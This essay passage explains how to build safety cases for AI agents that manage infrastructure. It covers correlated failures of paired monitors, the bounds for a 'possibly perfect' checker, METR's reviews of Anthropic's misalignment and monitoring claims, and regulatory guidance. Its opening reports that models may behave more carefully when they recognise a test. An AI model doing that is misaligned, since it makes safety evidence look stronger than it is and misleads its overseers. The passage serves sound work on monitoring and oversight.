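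A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found this in some scenarios and thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. If an agent took more care with an obviously artificial firewall than with a real one, the safety case would look stronger than it is. Testers could help prevent this by hiding planted faults among real changes, provided that something outside the agent's control stops the harmful faults from taking effect.

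Fault injection measures how often a gate misses a kind of error, but not how often agents make that error. Better tests cannot remove this limit, so the rate of 10 in 10,000 has to come from another source.

The evidence also goes out of date. Tuan and Sanyal tie each certificate to one version of an agent, so a new model needs new tests. A change to the network can also undermine the old results, because it may add a path that no check covers.

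### Why two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a company has two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their errors were independent, only 1% of harmful changes would get past both. A safety case that relied on the 1% figure would need evidence that the errors are independent, and showing that the monitors were developed separately is not enough.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures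 were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

The explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. In the formula that Littlewood and Rushby quote, the probability that both monitors fail is:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance

Here pA and pB are the two miss rates, and the covariance measures how far the same cases are difficult for both monitors. Suppose 90% of harmful changes are easy and each monitor misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 82% of those. Each monitor still misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share of harmful changes missed by both is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%.

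In this example, a second monitor still cuts the misses from 10% to 6.8%. Littlewood and Rushby also read the experiments as showing that diversity can help considerably on average, but not how much it helps a particular system. Two language-model judges often share errors, so the company would have to measure how often both miss the same change.

*Conservative bounds for the pfd* instead starts from a cautious estimate of the chance that two ordinary programs both fail, and shows how far a run of demands without a failure can lower that estimate.

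### A monitor that may be perfect

Multiplication is allowed in one special case, which came out of an assessment in the early 1990s of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two protection systems can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that someone might make that claim.

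Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple system "possibly perfect", which means that it may contain no fault that could ever cause the dangerous failure. Let pA be the probability that the complex system A fails on a given demand, and let pB now be the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. The protection fails only if both A and B fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
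2. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability that the protection fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its whole design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
5. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the chance of failure is at most pA × pB.

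In the snapshot example, A could be a language-model judge that lets through 10% of the deletions that would destroy the last copy. B could be a short program that allows a deletion only if the backup site returns a matching checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents. If assessors are 95% confident that the program is perfect, the bound is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

That 0.5% means that, out of 100 such deletions, at most 0.5 would get through on average. The program would most likely stop all of them, but in the worst case that the bound allows, there is a 5% chance that it adds no protection and about ten get through.

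Some faults would defeat both monitors. The inventory might list the wrong database as important, for example, and then both would protect the wrong file. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a shared fault:

P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

If C is 1%, the bound is about 1.5%, most of it from C. They suggest that 10⁻⁵ could be a cautious value for two systems that share almost nothing except their safety requirements. A gate and a judge that read the same company records share far more, so their C should be much higher. C also has to include the chance that the company chose the wrong rule to enforce.

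The assessors' own uncertainty can link the two numbers again. Suppose they think the team behind both monitors is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful team's judge misses 5% and its checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect. For a careless team, the figures are 15% and 9%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the average of the products is 0.7%, not the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, and relax the requirement of perfection to a failure probability too small to matter in practice.

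### Which monitors could qualify?

The checksum program might qualify because its job is narrow. Engineers can specify exactly which deletions it must block, keep the code to perhaps a hundred lines and use a proof checker to show that the code meets that specification. They must also prevent the agent from changing the program or supplying the checksums. If a test or an incident ever shows that the program failed to block one of those deletions, they can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace the whole program.

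A language-model judge such as auto mode cannot serve as system B, because its users already know that it makes mistakes. Its probability of being imperfect is therefore 1, and the bound pA × pB reduces to pA. The judge can still serve as system A, which needs only a measured miss rate.

Some rule checkers don't qualify either. A network simulator such as Batfish may model routers inaccurately, written rules can contradict one another, and nobody can fully define what counts as "unused".

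Letting either monitor block a change can also raise the number of false alarms, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.

### METR's review of a published case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the closest a leading AI company has come to publishing a full safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, makes numbered claims, some that dangerous tendencies are unlikely and others that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, describes tests of its monitoring, and lists the limitations of its argument.

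Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

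Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A conclusion can be right even if the case for it is weak. In May, METR (2026) found that another section of Anthropic's previous report, on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, with access to much more internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

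The same distinction matters for the firewall agent, because a year without a recorded loss may reflect good safeguards or poor detection. Limited capability, the reason to which Jurkovic and colleagues gave the most weight, does not provide reassurance here because deleting the wrong rule takes no special skill.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify such cases yet, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Her doubt applies mainly to the risk of losing control of powerful AI, which has no settled measurements. It is much easier to check a claim that a program blocks the deletion of any data that has no matching copy.

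### What official guidance requires

In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to monitor how AI systems behave in production. According to Tuan and Sanyal, NIST's Agent Standards Initiative, begun in February 2026, targets identity, security and interoperability. They note that there is not yet a standard for verifying business agents before deployment, as there is for aircraft, cars and medical devices.

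The EU AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must keep automatic logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to detect anomalies and stop it. Organisations that use one must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus amendments move the start date of these duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

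Many infrastructure agents will fall outside it. The Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, and an ordinary company's firewall may not be critical infrastructure.

The Act also requires providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, so the two-day period does not begin if nobody notices the failure.

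In December 2025, national cyber agencies, including those of the United States and Australia, published more specific principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings.

In 2026, cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) followed with guidance on AI agents. They advise companies to start with low-risk tasks, restrict each agent's access and monitor it continuously, but they set no maximum miss rate. They also advise companies that, until methods for testing agents mature, they should expect unexpected behaviour and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.
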